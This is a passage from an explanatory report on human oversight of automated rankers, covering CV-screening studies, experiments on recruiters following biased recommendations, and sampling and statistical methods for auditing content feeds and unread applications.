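It is less clear whether the recruiters noticed anything wrong. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters may have aimed for diversity, consciously or not, but gender was hidden, so they would have had to guess it from details such as career histories. They may instead have judged CVs by criteria that differed from the model's and happened to favour women more. A second opinion can correct a bias without anyone detecting it, but an employer could not count on this happening with another ranker or another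 kind of bias.

The highest ratio, 0.876, came from searching after using the list. The averages imply that around three-quarters of the contacts in these jobs came from such searches. A search can reach people the system never recommended, so Jobindex's recruiters could look beyond the cut-off. The recruiter with 400 applications has no way to do this unless the employer arranges one, for example by having someone read a sample of the applications below the cut-off.

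Kaya and Bogers think that seeing the recommendations improved the later searches, because recruiters who only searched reached 0.813. But this again compares results across the two groups of jobs. Another possible explanation is that recruiters who have already contacted the obvious matches from the list then search for different kinds of candidates. In that case, the list changed whom they searched for without changing how well they judged candidates.

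The measure also has a weakness, because it compares the people selected with everyone whose CV was available, whether or not they were qualified for the job. An agency that fills many vacancies for electricians will have a low ratio even if it chooses fairly, because men account for 81% of the CVs in that category. But the mix of jobs does not explain everything. When Kaya and Bogers compared people within each of 87 job categories, women were overrepresented among those contacted in only 13. In childcare, women accounted for 64% of the CVs, yet a woman's chance of being contacted was 0.73 times a man's. Kaya and Bogers did not split these figures by whether recruiters had used the list.

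At Jobindex, jobs with a more even balance of women and men drew no fewer positive replies from candidates. The better balance therefore did not appear to reduce candidates' interest, but Jobindex does not know whom employers eventually hired.

### A CV sorter that rejects nobody

An employer could also remove the cut-off and use software only to suggest a reading order. AcademicTransfer, a Dutch platform for academic vacancies, offers appointment committees a tool of this kind. A committee uploads the applicants' CVs and marks a few as relevant or irrelevant. A small model learns from each mark and re-orders the rest. The model never learns from past hiring decisions, and the tool deletes it when the session ends.

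In *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026) audited the tool, which some of them had built. They used a language model to write 300 CVs for a real assistant professorship, in four tiers of 75, and counted the top two tiers as relevant. A committee reading in the tool's order would find 95% of the relevant CVs after reading 49% of the pile. It would have to read 63% in the order the tool guessed before any CVs were marked, and 95% in an arbitrary order. The best possible figure was 47.5%, since half of the CVs were relevant.

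No committee took part. Mohammadi and colleagues entered the correct marks themselves or simulated them, so the result describes the order, not what people would do with it. They also found that the test was easier than they had intended, because the language model had written longer CVs for stronger candidates. The shortest CV in the top tier had 5,263 characters and the longest in any other tier had 5,243, so sorting by length alone put all 75 of the best candidates in the first 75 places.

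Someone who checked only those first 75 CVs would have found every one excellent and had no reason to suspect that the ranker was counting characters. The fault appeared only lower down the list, where the ranker had placed some relevant but short CVs. A reader would have had to go through 64% of the pile to find 95% of the relevant CVs.

The researchers then generated a second set of CVs with similar lengths in every tier. The main result held. After 24 marks, a reader needed 48.2% of the pile, close to the best possible 47.5%. But counting how often a CV mentioned the conferences and journals named in the job advertisement now separated the tiers almost perfectly, so this count had replaced length as a shortcut.

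The "half the pile" figure does not apply to ordinary vacancies, where far fewer than half of the applicants are likely to be suitable. When Mohammadi and colleagues reduced the share of relevant CVs to 10%, the reader reached 95% of them after reading 16% of the pile. At that rate, the employer with 400 applications and 40 suitable applicants would need to read about 64 applications, more than three times as many as the recruiter opens.

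Mohammadi and colleagues say that the committee still reads every CV, yet they measure success by how early it could stop. The tool saves reading only if the committee does stop, and the committee then sets its own cut-off, below which CVs go unread. In this test, stopping once 95% of the relevant candidates had been found would leave out seven of the 150. A committee that reads to the end loses nobody, but the tool then helps only by letting it read the candidates most likely to be relevant before it gets tired.

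### The cost of asking people about uncertain cases

Many oversight proposals have the software pass difficult cases to a person. The EDPS recommends that automated systems alert an operator to unclear cases, and Nair and colleagues suggest extra manual review for candidates whose rank is very uncertain. AcademicTransfer's tool originally had a button for this, which opened the CV with the model's least certain prediction so the reviewer could mark it.

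In the simulations, following the button's suggestions increased the amount of reading. After 120 marks, a committee that followed them needed to read 81.7% of the pile to find 95% of the relevant CVs, counting those it had already marked. A committee that marked randomly chosen CVs needed to read 69.1%, and one that made no marks needed to read 65.3%.

To find 95% of the 150 relevant CVs, the committee had to find 143. It first read the 120 CVs the model was uncertain about, most of which it would otherwise have skipped. Only about 22 of the 120 were relevant, which left 121 to find. Even with the remaining pile in perfect order, the committee would have had to read 120 + 121 = 241 of the 300 CVs, or 80.3%.

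Asking about uncertain cases required extra reading, but it was the only method that never missed a relevant CV in the tests. Random marking missed 3% to 4% of them. Mohammadi and colleagues nevertheless changed the button to suggest CVs from across the range of scores, and they advise reviewers to stop after a couple of dozen. A committee that cares more about missed candidates than about time might reasonably have kept the old version.

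Showing uncertainty can also mislead reviewers. Nair and colleagues built a prototype screen with a separate table for candidates whose ranks were uncertain, and discussed it with 30 recruiters, personnel specialists and policymakers. One participant pointed out that recruiters might blame the candidate for uncertainty that came from the model.

### Following biased recommendations

Mohammadi and colleagues' simulations assume that reviewers judge each CV correctly. Real reviewers also see the software's assessment, and several experiments have tested how far they follow it.

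For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited 528 people in the United States through an online research platform. Each participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified. Two of them were white men, and the other two were men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the fifth candidate had to choose two from one group and one from the other, so the researchers could count how often participants chose more white candidates.

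The participants first chose without help and then saw recommendations. The researchers had varied how biased these recommendations were. These are the results for well-paid jobs.

| Recommendations | How often they favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
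| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants reproduced moderate bias almost exactly. Wilson says that people accepted the bias unless it was obvious. This may overstate how much they resisted obvious bias, because when the recommendations favoured one group every time, participants still followed them in about nine cases out of ten. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor shifted their choices in some conditions. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand increased the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype for a job by about 13%, although no single comparison was statistically significant.

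The experiment does not show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate to follow a recommendation. The four candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the recommendation, and it was a convenient way to break the tie. But Nair and colleagues found that near-ties are common around a cut-off, where a small bias in the ranker determines whose application gets read. Each participant also saw only one moderately and one severely biased set of recommendations, too few to reveal the pattern that the researchers saw across 1,526 shortlists.

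Most participants were not professional recruiters, though those with hiring experience did no better. Their working conditions also differed from those at Jobindex, where recruiters could not see names and could look for candidates elsewhere. Even at Jobindex, the people recruiters contacted from the list included a smaller share of women than the people they found through their own searches.

A feature of AcademicTransfer's tool may add to the problem. When a reviewer's mark differs greatly from the model's score, the tool flags a conflict and suggests a second look. Reviewers can keep their original mark. But a reviewer who wrongly agrees with the model gets no such prompt, so the feature encourages people to reconsider only when they disagree with the model.

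### Effort and the quality of the software

People may also read less carefully when they trust the software. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, explains this with a simple model. A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and checking a candidate properly guarantees one but costs an effort *C*, which is less than one half. After seeing the software's advice, the recruiter thinks that the candidate is good with probability *P*. Checking is worthwhile only if

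*C* < *P* < 1 − *C*.

If *C* is 0.2, the recruiter checks candidates whose chance of being good is between 20% and 80%, and follows the software on the rest. As the software improves, more candidates fall outside that range. The recruiter then checks fewer candidates and misses more of the software's remaining errors, so better software can in theory lead to worse decisions.

In a ranked list, the doubtful candidates would tend to be in the middle, around the cut-off. A recruiter who behaved as the model predicts would want to check candidates on both sides of the cut-off, but the screen shows only those above it.

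Dell'Acqua tested the theory on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. The applications came from an international survey that had measured the applicants' skills, so the recruiters' judgments could be checked. The recruiters saw one application at a time, so the study tested how people judge individual applications, not how they review a ranked list. Some recruiters had no help. The others had software that was right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time, and they knew how accurate theirs was.

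The effect on effort was fairly clear. Recruiters without help spent about 20 seconds on each application, those with the 85% software slightly less, and those with the 75% software about 10 seconds more. The effect on accuracy was much weaker. Recruiters without help were right 72% of the time, those with the 85% software 74%, and those with the 75% software 75%. The one-point difference between the two software groups could easily be chance. The group with the 75% software did better only on a score that also counted how confident the recruiters were, and that result was on the border of statistical significance.

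Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a different lesson from the same numbers. In his reading, the recruiters with the 85% software scored 11 points lower than if they had accepted all its advice, and even those who knew their software was almost always right were correct only 85% of the time. These recruiters overrode the software too often, or at the wrong moments. Collins would remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. He also doubts that the effect on accuracy would replicate, partly because the descriptions of the two imperfect tools differed in several words besides the percentages.

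Collins's conclusion suits a task with one measurable criterion and software of known accuracy. An employer with 400 applications usually has neither, and may want a person to watch for problems that no score measures, such as unfair treatment. His calculation is still a useful warning against judging oversight by how often people disagree with the ranker, because many of their corrections may be mistakes.

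### Green's critique of oversight rules

Requiring people to review software may itself cause harm if they do it this unreliably. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes this argument from a survey of 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. It first presents evidence that restrictions on "solely" automated decisions are easy to avoid by adding a nominal reviewer, and that reviewers with real discretion tend to override good advice and follow bad advice. Explanations of the software should help reviewers, but they often increase reviewers' trust in it even when it is wrong.

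The second step is that the rules lead lawmakers and the public to believe a person will catch the errors, so they accept software they would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the front-line reviewer instead of the managers who bought the system or the company that sold it.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, at sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it relied on judges to use their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score if it may only support decisions that judges would have reached without it. A score meant to improve their decisions has to influence them, so its quality matters a great deal.

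The same argument applies to an employer that points to the recruiter as its safeguard. The recruiter's care with 20 applications may reassure managers about a ranker whose worst mistakes are among the 380 the recruiter didn't read. If a good applicant was ranked 90th, blaming the recruiter would also be unfair, because the recruiter did not choose the ranker and may not have chosen how many applications to read.

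A post on Verfassungsblog (2025) warns that the EU's rules on human involvement could create only the appearance of oversight. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, by the researchers who ran the screening experiment, argues that requiring a human in the loop does not address how biased software influences that human.

The EDPS is more hopeful. It agrees that adding a person does not by itself improve decisions, but holds that oversight can work if organisations design it carefully around the limits of both people and software. Where people rely heavily on recommendations, it says the organisation should presume that the process is automated and build its safeguards accordingly.

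The Jobindex figures also count against the strongest version of Green's first step, because contacting the top picks automatically would have produced a less even balance of women and men than letting recruiters choose from the list. Green does not propose removing people. He wants a public agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. Private employers have no comparable public process, but they could still be required to produce the evidence. Jobindex could produce it because it had logged what its recruiters saw, opened and chose, in jobs with and without the list.

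Green also defines human oversight narrowly, as judgment made when an algorithm produces a particular result. His criticism therefore applies directly to a recruiter reading the first 20 applications, and much less to someone who monitors a ranker's behaviour across hundreds of vacancies.

Evidence that human oversight is effective is hard to collect. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that inspectors can check documentation or accuracy against fixed standards, but have no similarly easy way to tell whether oversight works.

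## Reviewing rankings by sample

An employer can have someone read a random sample of the 380 unopened applications to estimate how many good applicants the ranker placed below the cut-off. The same method works for a feed with three billion impressions a day. The overseer decides what to count, draws the sample, judges each case against a written standard, and estimates how common a fault is and how uncertain that estimate is. The overseer should also decide beforehand which results will lead to action.

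### What to count

The usual sampling unit for a feed is the impression. Companies call the share of impressions that show rule-breaking content *prevalence*. Facebook (2019) compared prevalence to the concentration of a pollutant in the air, reasoning that content does harm when people see it.

Ranking content by the number of people who saw it can give different results from ranking it by impressions. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* explains that someone who sees the same post every morning for a week adds seven views but only one viewer. Facebook had ranked websites by a measure close to the number of people reached. When The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook’s Most Popular Content* (2021) instead counted impressions in the feeds of a panel of 1,315 users, the results changed, and many sensationalist news and opinion sites appeared more often than mainstream news.

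An overseer can also sample whole lists to check for repetition or lack of variety, or sample user sessions to see what one person saw over an evening. None of these samples can include an item that nobody saw, so the overseer needs a separate sample to check the rejected items.

### How many cases to read

If a fault affects a share *p* of impressions, the chance that *n* randomly chosen impressions include at least one case is

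1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a fault that affects 1 impression in 10,000, a random sample needs about 30,000 impressions to have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty one. For any rare fault, the sample size needed for a 95% chance is about 3 divided by the fault's rate. At ten seconds each, 30,000 impressions would take one person about 83 hours to review, compared with 8.3 million hours for a full day's feed. The size of the feed hardly affects the sample needed, so a service with a tenth of the impressions would need a sample of the same size.

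One case shows that the fault exists but gives only a rough idea of how common it is. The usual 95% margin for an estimated rate is

± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

If 60 of 30,000 sampled impressions break a rule, the estimated violation rate is 0.20%, with a margin of error of 0.05 percentage points either way. Halving the margin would take four times as many impressions.

### Uniform, view-weighted and stratified samples

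A uniform sample of posts gives every post the same chance of selection. A view-weighted sample selects posts in proportion to their impressions. In Facebook's example, a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to be selected than one seen once. Drawing impressions at random weights posts the same way.

Suppose the feed draws on 50 million posts, and one harmful post gets 30 million of the day's three billion impressions. A uniform sample of 10,000 posts has a 1 in 5,000 chance of including that post, while a random sample of 10,000 impressions would show it about 100 times. But the uniform sample is better for questions about authors. For example, an overseer checking whether the ranker buries posts from new accounts needs to look at posts with very few views.

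In a stratified sample, the overseer divides the impressions into groups and samples each group separately. The overseer can sample more heavily where faults are likely, but must correct for the unequal chances of selection. In the next example, an automated filter has flagged some posts as risky, and the overseer samples equally from the flagged and unflagged impressions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
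|---|---|---|
| Impressions in the feed | 30 million | 2,970 million |
| Impressions sampled | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Rule-breaking impressions in the sample | 250 | 2 |
| Impressions that each sampled one represents | 6,000 | 594,000 |
| Estimated rule-breaking impressions | 1.5 million | 1.19 million |

The raw rate in the sample is 252 in 10,000, or 2.5%. The corrected rate is 2.69 million in three billion, or 0.09%, so an overseer who forgot the correction would overstate the problem by a factor of 28. Almost half of the estimate comes from the two cases among the unflagged impressions, so its margin of error is about 0.055 percentage points, only slightly smaller than the 0.06 points from 10,000 impressions drawn at random. The overseer gets 252 examples to study instead of about nine, but this filter misses too many cases to make the estimate much more precise.

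Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a more flexible version that Pinterest, an image-sharing service, has run daily for over a year. Each post has its own chance of selection, and the estimate is

rate = Σ(*v* × *y* ÷ *p*) ÷ Σ(*v* ÷ *p*).

For each sampled post, *v* is the number of impressions it received that day, *y* is 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and *p* is now its chance of selection at each draw. Dividing by *p* gives more weight to posts that were unlikely to be drawn. In a purely view-weighted sample, *v* ÷ *p* is the same for every post, so the rate is the share of sampled posts that break the rule.

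Pinterest sets each post's chance of being sampled roughly in proportion to its impressions multiplied by a risk score from a safety model. A small constant added to the score gives every post that anyone saw some chance of being sampled. Across three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained between 6 and 11 times as many rule-breaking posts as samples weighted by impressions alone.

In a simulation, using the risk scores narrowed the range of uncertainty by about 46%. But when Dobi and colleagues raised the scores to the fourth power to focus more on risky posts, the range became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain scores. A few posts that were very unlikely to be selected carried very large weights, so 10,000 judged posts gave only about as much information as 100 equally weighted ones. Poor risk scores had a smaller effect, widening the range by up to 63% but leaving the average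 estimate almost unchanged.

### Sampling the pile the ranker put aside

Lawyers have long sampled documents that were ranked too low to be reviewed. In American litigation, a party may have to find the relevant documents among millions. Software ranks the documents, and reviewers read from the top until they decide to stop. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines *elusion* as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant. In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the unreviewed documents and count the relevant ones.

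A sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, which led to what the same paper calls an "odd fixation" on that number. Under one resulting rule, reviewers stop once they have reviewed 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for each relevant document found.

Two percentage points is a coarse margin when relevant documents are rare. Suppose reviewers have found 10,000 relevant documents and left a million unread. They sample 2,399 of the unread documents and find that 24 are relevant. Elusion is only 1%, but that means about 10,000 missed documents, as many as the reviewers found. *Recall*, the share of all relevant documents that the review found, is therefore about 50%. Allowing for sampling error, it could be from about 42% to 63%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) complains that people selling and promoting these methods have grossly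 exaggerated how accurately samples can measure recall, and that quoting the margin of error makes matters worse.

American courts have accepted this kind of sampling without setting a general pass mark. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), an early decision approving ranking software for document review, the protocol called for checking 2,399 documents that the software had excluded. A 2018 order in the *Broiler Chicken* antitrust litigation required a sample of 2,000 documents that the software had excluded and 1,000 that people had reviewed. The person judging these documents was not allowed to know which group each came from. The order described recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review but not proof of one, because it also mattered which documents the review had missed.

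The employer with 400 applications can run the same test on the 380 that the recruiter never opened. Suppose someone reads 60 of them, chosen at random, and finds nobody suitable. If the 380 included 17 suitable people, a random sample of 60 would miss all of them about one time in 20, so the employer cannot rule out with 95% confidence that about 17 remain. The table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes and gives the reading time at five minutes per application.

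| Unread applications sampled, none suitable | Reading time | Suitable people who could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 51 |
| 60 | 5 hours | 17 |
| 120 | 10 hours | 7 |
| 200 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 3 |

To check a ranking, a reviewer therefore has to read a larger share of a small pool than of a huge feed. To be fairly sure that hardly anyone suitable remains, the employer has to read about half of the applications the ranker was meant to let it skip.

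A modest sample can still reveal a bad ranking. In the earlier example, the ranker put only 14 of 40 suitable people in the top 20, leaving 26 among the 380 unread. A sample of 60 from the unread pile would contain about four of them and would miss them all only 1% of the time. An employer who found four would estimate that the pile held about 25 suitable people, with a range of about 9 to 59, and would have good reason to read further.

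The blinding in the *Broiler Chicken* order would also work in recruitment. A reviewer who knows that every application came from the bottom of the list may expect to find no strong candidates, so the employer could mix in some applications from the top 20 and remove the ranks.

### Rater programmes at Google, YouTube and Meta

Google pays thousands of outside raters to judge search results against public guidelines. It uses their ratings to evaluate changes to its ranking systems, and a rating does not directly change the position of the page rated. Researchers similarly test search systems by asking trained assessors how relevant each result is to a fixed set of queries. In one of the comparisons by Rezk and colleagues, a keyword ranker scored 0.09 for the query "famous doctor" and a neural ranker scored 1, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for relevant results near the top.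 Such a test can show which of two rankers is better for the chosen queries, but it does not estimate how often users see something harmful.

YouTube estimates the share of views that are of rule-breaking videos, excluding spam, and calls this its *violative view rate*. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the company samples views and sends the videos to reviewers. YouTube (2021) announced a rate of 0.16% to 0.18% in April 2021. The NZ Herald reported that the rate had been 0.63% to 0.72% at the end of 2017, and that YouTube would not say how many views this meant in total. Google also asked an outside expert, whose review is in a report from the consultancy Analysis Group, to check the sampling.

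Meta publishes prevalence figures for each quarter. In the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), violent and graphic content accounted for 0.20% to 0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.15% to 0.16% at the end of 2025. Meta attributes the rise to world events. Adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. In a feed with three billion impressions a day, a rate of 0.20% would mean six million impressions of such content a day.

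These rates measure rule-breaking as the company defines it, so a new rule can change them even if the feed stays the same. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that stricter rules on online gambling slightly raised the violative view rate in 2025.

Changes in how reviewers work can have a larger effect. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the prevalence of nudity on Instagram as 0.06% to 0.07% in one quarter and 0.09% to 0.11% in the next. Meta says that it only "appeared to increase", because better training and procedures had changed how reviewers labelled the samples. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), better training also raised the measured rate of violent content on Facebook. An overseer who saw only the trend could have concluded that the ranker was getting worse. Having raters judge some old cases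 again after each change in training or procedures would help to separate changes in labelling from changes in the ranker.

### When raters disagree

A written standard reduces disagreement only if raters can apply it. According to YouTube's *Singapore Code of Practice for Online Safety Transparency Report* (2025), the company's most experienced moderators try new guidelines first, and if they reach a very high level of accuracy, hundreds of others with different languages and backgrounds try them too. An employer could run a smaller test by asking two people to judge the same 20 applications before they start on the sample. If their judgments differ, "suitable" might need to be replaced with a more specific standard, such as "meets all four of the listed requirements".

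Simple percentages of agreement are misleading when faults are rare. Suppose that two raters each judge the same 10,000 impressions, each marks 20 as rule-breaking, and they agree on only 10 of these. They have given the same answer 99.8% of the time, mostly about harmless posts. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that allows for chance, is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

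Chance alone would produce 99.6% agreement here, so κ is about 0.5. That is a much better description of two people who agreed on half of the cases that mattered.

The usual remedy for rater error is to ask more people. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), which explains how the company checks its content removals, two people may review a case, with a third to break ties. If each rater independently gets 5% of cases wrong, a majority of three gets only about 0.7% wrong. But mistakes are not independent when raters misread the same vague sentence in the guidelines. A third rater would probably misread it too, so those cases call for a clearer rule.

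Raters can also share a misplaced trust in the ranker. Rezk and colleagues recruited 21 people on a university campus, many of them students, and asked them to examine search results, some of them deliberately manipulated. After using a convincing neural ranker, participants examined its results less critically and missed manipulations. The groups were small, but the finding is another reason to hide from raters which system produced a list and where each item ranked.

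### Language models as raters

Some companies now use language models for much of this judging. At Pinterest, a model receives the post and a written policy, then returns a label, a short reason and a level of confidence. Dobi and colleagues report that this costs about 95% less per label than human review, and that the system handles more than a million items a day. On test cases that experts had labelled, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy. Before launching a measurement, Pinterest compares the model's results with the majority view of three people. After launch, people keep checking a random part of the sample.

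When a fault is rare, even a small rate of false alarms can greatly inflate its measured rate. Suppose that 1,000 of a million impressions break a rule. A model that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 900 real cases and 999 false ones. The measured rate would be 0.19%, nearly twice the true rate of 0.10%. Missing a tenth of the real cases distorts the measured rate far less, so Pinterest writes its instructions to the model mainly to avoid false alarms.

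The overseer can correct the measured rate if the model's error rates are known:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (share of real cases caught − false-positive rate).

In the example this gives (0.0019 − 0.001) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.10%. But people have to measure the false-positive rate too. If they check 3,000 harmless posts and find that the model wrongly flagged three, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.29%. The corrected rate could then be anything from zero to 0.19%. Using a model to label posts therefore does not remove the need for a large human-labelled sample when the fault is this rare.

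Pinterest usually gives its own teams the uncorrected rate and applies the correction only when false positives become significant. Dobi and colleagues say that most false positives are borderline posts, so an inflated rate still reflects a worse experience for users. Using the uncorrected rate is reasonable for watching a trend, but less so for telling a regulator how much rule-breaking content people saw.

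A change of model can also look like a change in the feed. The models that Pinterest compared differed by more than ten percentage points in the share of real cases they caught. Meta announced in March 2026 that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence. The next report included the fall in nudity on Facebook, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Part of the fall could instead come from the new way of measuring, and nobody outside Meta can tell from the published figures.

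The employer with 400 applications could have a language model read the 380 unread ones in minutes. This would remove the sampling error, but the model would make its own mistakes and might share the ranker's weaknesses. If both favoured long CVs, as the ranker in the AcademicTransfer test did, the model would not catch short ones that the ranker had placed too low. A person should therefore still read a random sample, including applications that the ranker and the model both rejected.

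### Deciding in advance when to act

An employer that finds two suitable people among the 60 may be tempted to reclassify them as unsuitable. A rule written beforehand makes this harder. It could, for example, require the recruiter to read down to 100th place if the sample contains anyone suitable, and to read all 400 applications if it contains four or more.

The employer can also calculate how well such a rule would work. If the unread pile contained 26 suitable people, there would be a 99% chance that the sample included at least one and the recruiter read further. If the pile contained only five, the chance would be 58%. An employer that considers missing five suitable people unacceptable needs a larger sample.

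For a feed, the overseer usually watches for a change in the rate. Pinterest compares one week's average with another's and alerts a member of staff if the difference exceeds a threshold set for that policy. The threshold is based on the smallest change that the sample can reliably detect. With independent daily samples, and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, this is roughly

smallest detectable change = 0.76 × daily margin ÷ usual rate.

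If the daily margin is 8% of the usual rate, the overseer can detect a weekly change of about 6%. Pinterest's figures, based on 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, range from 5% to 6.5%. These are best cases, because the formula leaves out slower shifts in topics or in raters' judgments. Dobi and colleagues report that such shifts often cause more of the daily variation than sampling error does, and a larger sample would not reduce the variation they cause. Testing every week at the usual 5% level would also produce two or three false alarms a year for each policy from random variation alone.

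When an alert goes off, Pinterest labels the same posts again and sends those with the greatest influence on the estimate to experts. It is especially suspicious of sudden rises, because raters' mistakes tend to push a very low rate upwards. But a company that rechecks rises and accepts falls will tend to understate the problem over time. Rechecking the labels from a few randomly chosen weeks would show whether this was happening.

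### Harm that samples miss

A rater who judges one impression at a time will miss harm that builds up over a sequence. One video about dieting may break no rule, but fifty in an evening could harm a teenager. YouTube limits repeated recommendations of certain content to young people for this reason, and critics of TikTok's "rabbit holes" describe a similar pattern.

The overseer can instead sample whole days of viewing, but this takes much more reviewing. If each user sees 300 posts a day, the 30,000 impressions from the earlier calculation cover only 100 users. A sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including an affected user only if the pattern affects at least about 3% of users, which is 300,000 people in a service with 10 million users. A language model could read many more sequences, but it would need a written standard for when a series of acceptable videos becomes harmful, which is harder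 to write than a rule about one video.

An average rate also doesn't show how unevenly people experience harm. A prevalence of 0.1% in the feed means three million harmful impressions a day. If they were spread evenly, about 2.6 million people would see at least one, and most would see only one. The same total could come from 10,000 people whose feeds contained only harmful posts. Dobi and colleagues propose, as future work, measuring the share of users who see at least one harmful post, perhaps by sampling users first and then impressions within each user's feed. That share would still not distinguish someone who saw one harmful post from someone who saw 300.

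An overall average can also hide problems in small groups. Suppose that posts in one language make up 0.5% of impressions and that 4% of them break the rules. Those violations add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate. A random sample of 10,000 impressions would include about 50 in that language, and there is a 13% chance that none of the 50 would break a rule. According to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), an independent group suggested publishing the prevalence of some violations for particular parts of the world, which would help. An overseer can also take a separate, larger sample from each language.

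This works only for groups the overseer can identify. Pinterest can break its results down by country, by the age of the content and by where on the service people saw it, but the sampling does not use individual users' identities. That protects privacy, but it means the company cannot use the same sample to check whether, say, people with eating disorders see more harmful posts than others.

Even an accurate estimate does not help people outside the sample. Meta estimates that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted in the third quarter of 2025. For 200 billion items, that could still be up to 200 million mistakes. The error rate is much higher as a share of enforcement actions. By mid-2026, about 9% of those on Facebook were wrong. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that the company has deleted accounts by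 mistake and that the only way to appeal is often through more AI.

Being sampled may not help either. Pinterest uses its labels only for measurement, so a harmful post that a rater identifies stays up unless another process removes it. The employer could invite any suitable applicants found among the 60 sampled to an interview. The other 320 applications would remain unread, and a good applicant among them could not know that the employer had checked the ranker and found it acceptable.

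## Testing a ranker by changing one input

An employer can learn from a sample of unread applications that the ranker placed several good older applicants below the cut-off, but not whether age was the reason. A *counterfactual audit* tests what the ranker would have produced if something had been different. In its simplest form, the *paired-input test*, the overseer runs the same ranker on two inputs that differ in one respect and compares the results. If two CVs differ only in the name at the top, and the ranker places one 12th and the other 31st, the name caused the difference.

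Researchers first used such pairs on human employers. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, trace the method to a 2004 study by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. In that study, CVs with distinctively white-sounding names drew substantially more callbacks than otherwise identical CVs with distinctively Black-sounding names. Software is easier to test than employers because an overseer can give it thousands of near-identical CVs with little effort.

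### CVs that differ in a group signal

Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, automated the method for applicant tracking systems, the software employers use to store and rank applications. They ranked 100 CVs for each of five jobs. Language models wrote the CVs without names, ages or other personal details. Some CVs suited the job and others did not, so the test could detect whether a signal lowered the ranking of good applicants and whether it raised the ranking of unsuitable ones.

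The models then wrote nine versions of each CV. Each had to keep the same skills and experience but add signs of the applicant's sex, ethnic origin, age, distance from the workplace, languages or disability. The ranker scored each CV from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the job description. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the nine versions.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
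|---|---|---|
| Change in score | Average change from the neutral CV | +0.0013 to +0.0074 |
| Change in rank | Average number of places moved, out of 100 | 4.3 to 5.3 |
| Flip rate | Share of all CVs that entered or left the top 10 | 1.6% to 3.2% |
| Retention | Share of the neutral top 10 that stayed there | 84% to 92% |
| Impact ratio | Retention divided by that of the neutral CVs (100%) | 0.84 to 0.92 |
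| Recall | Share of suitable CVs in the top 15 (neutral: 84%) | 82% to 88% |
| nDCG | How near the top the suitable CVs came, from 0 to 1 (neutral: 0.786) | 0.780 to 0.844 |
| Equal opportunity | Gap from the neutral CVs in the share of suitable CVs reaching the top 15 | 0 to 4 points |
| Equalised odds | The larger of that gap and the same gap for unsuitable CVs | 0 to 4 points |

Under the limits the team had set, 86 of the 90 results passed, four needed investigation and none failed. Seven of the passes were guaranteed because they compared the neutral CVs with themselves. The version for an older woman with a disability had the largest changes in score and rank, with its average score going up, and it accounted for one of the four results that needed investigation.

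The study is a worked example on invented CVs, not an audit of a working system. It cannot isolate the effect of any one signal because every version changed at least two at once, so a gain from one could have hidden a loss from another. Before scoring, a language model also reduced each CV to a few fields such as role, skills and education. That step probably removed many of the signals, so a ranker that reads the whole CV could react quite differently.

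### From a change of score to a change of place

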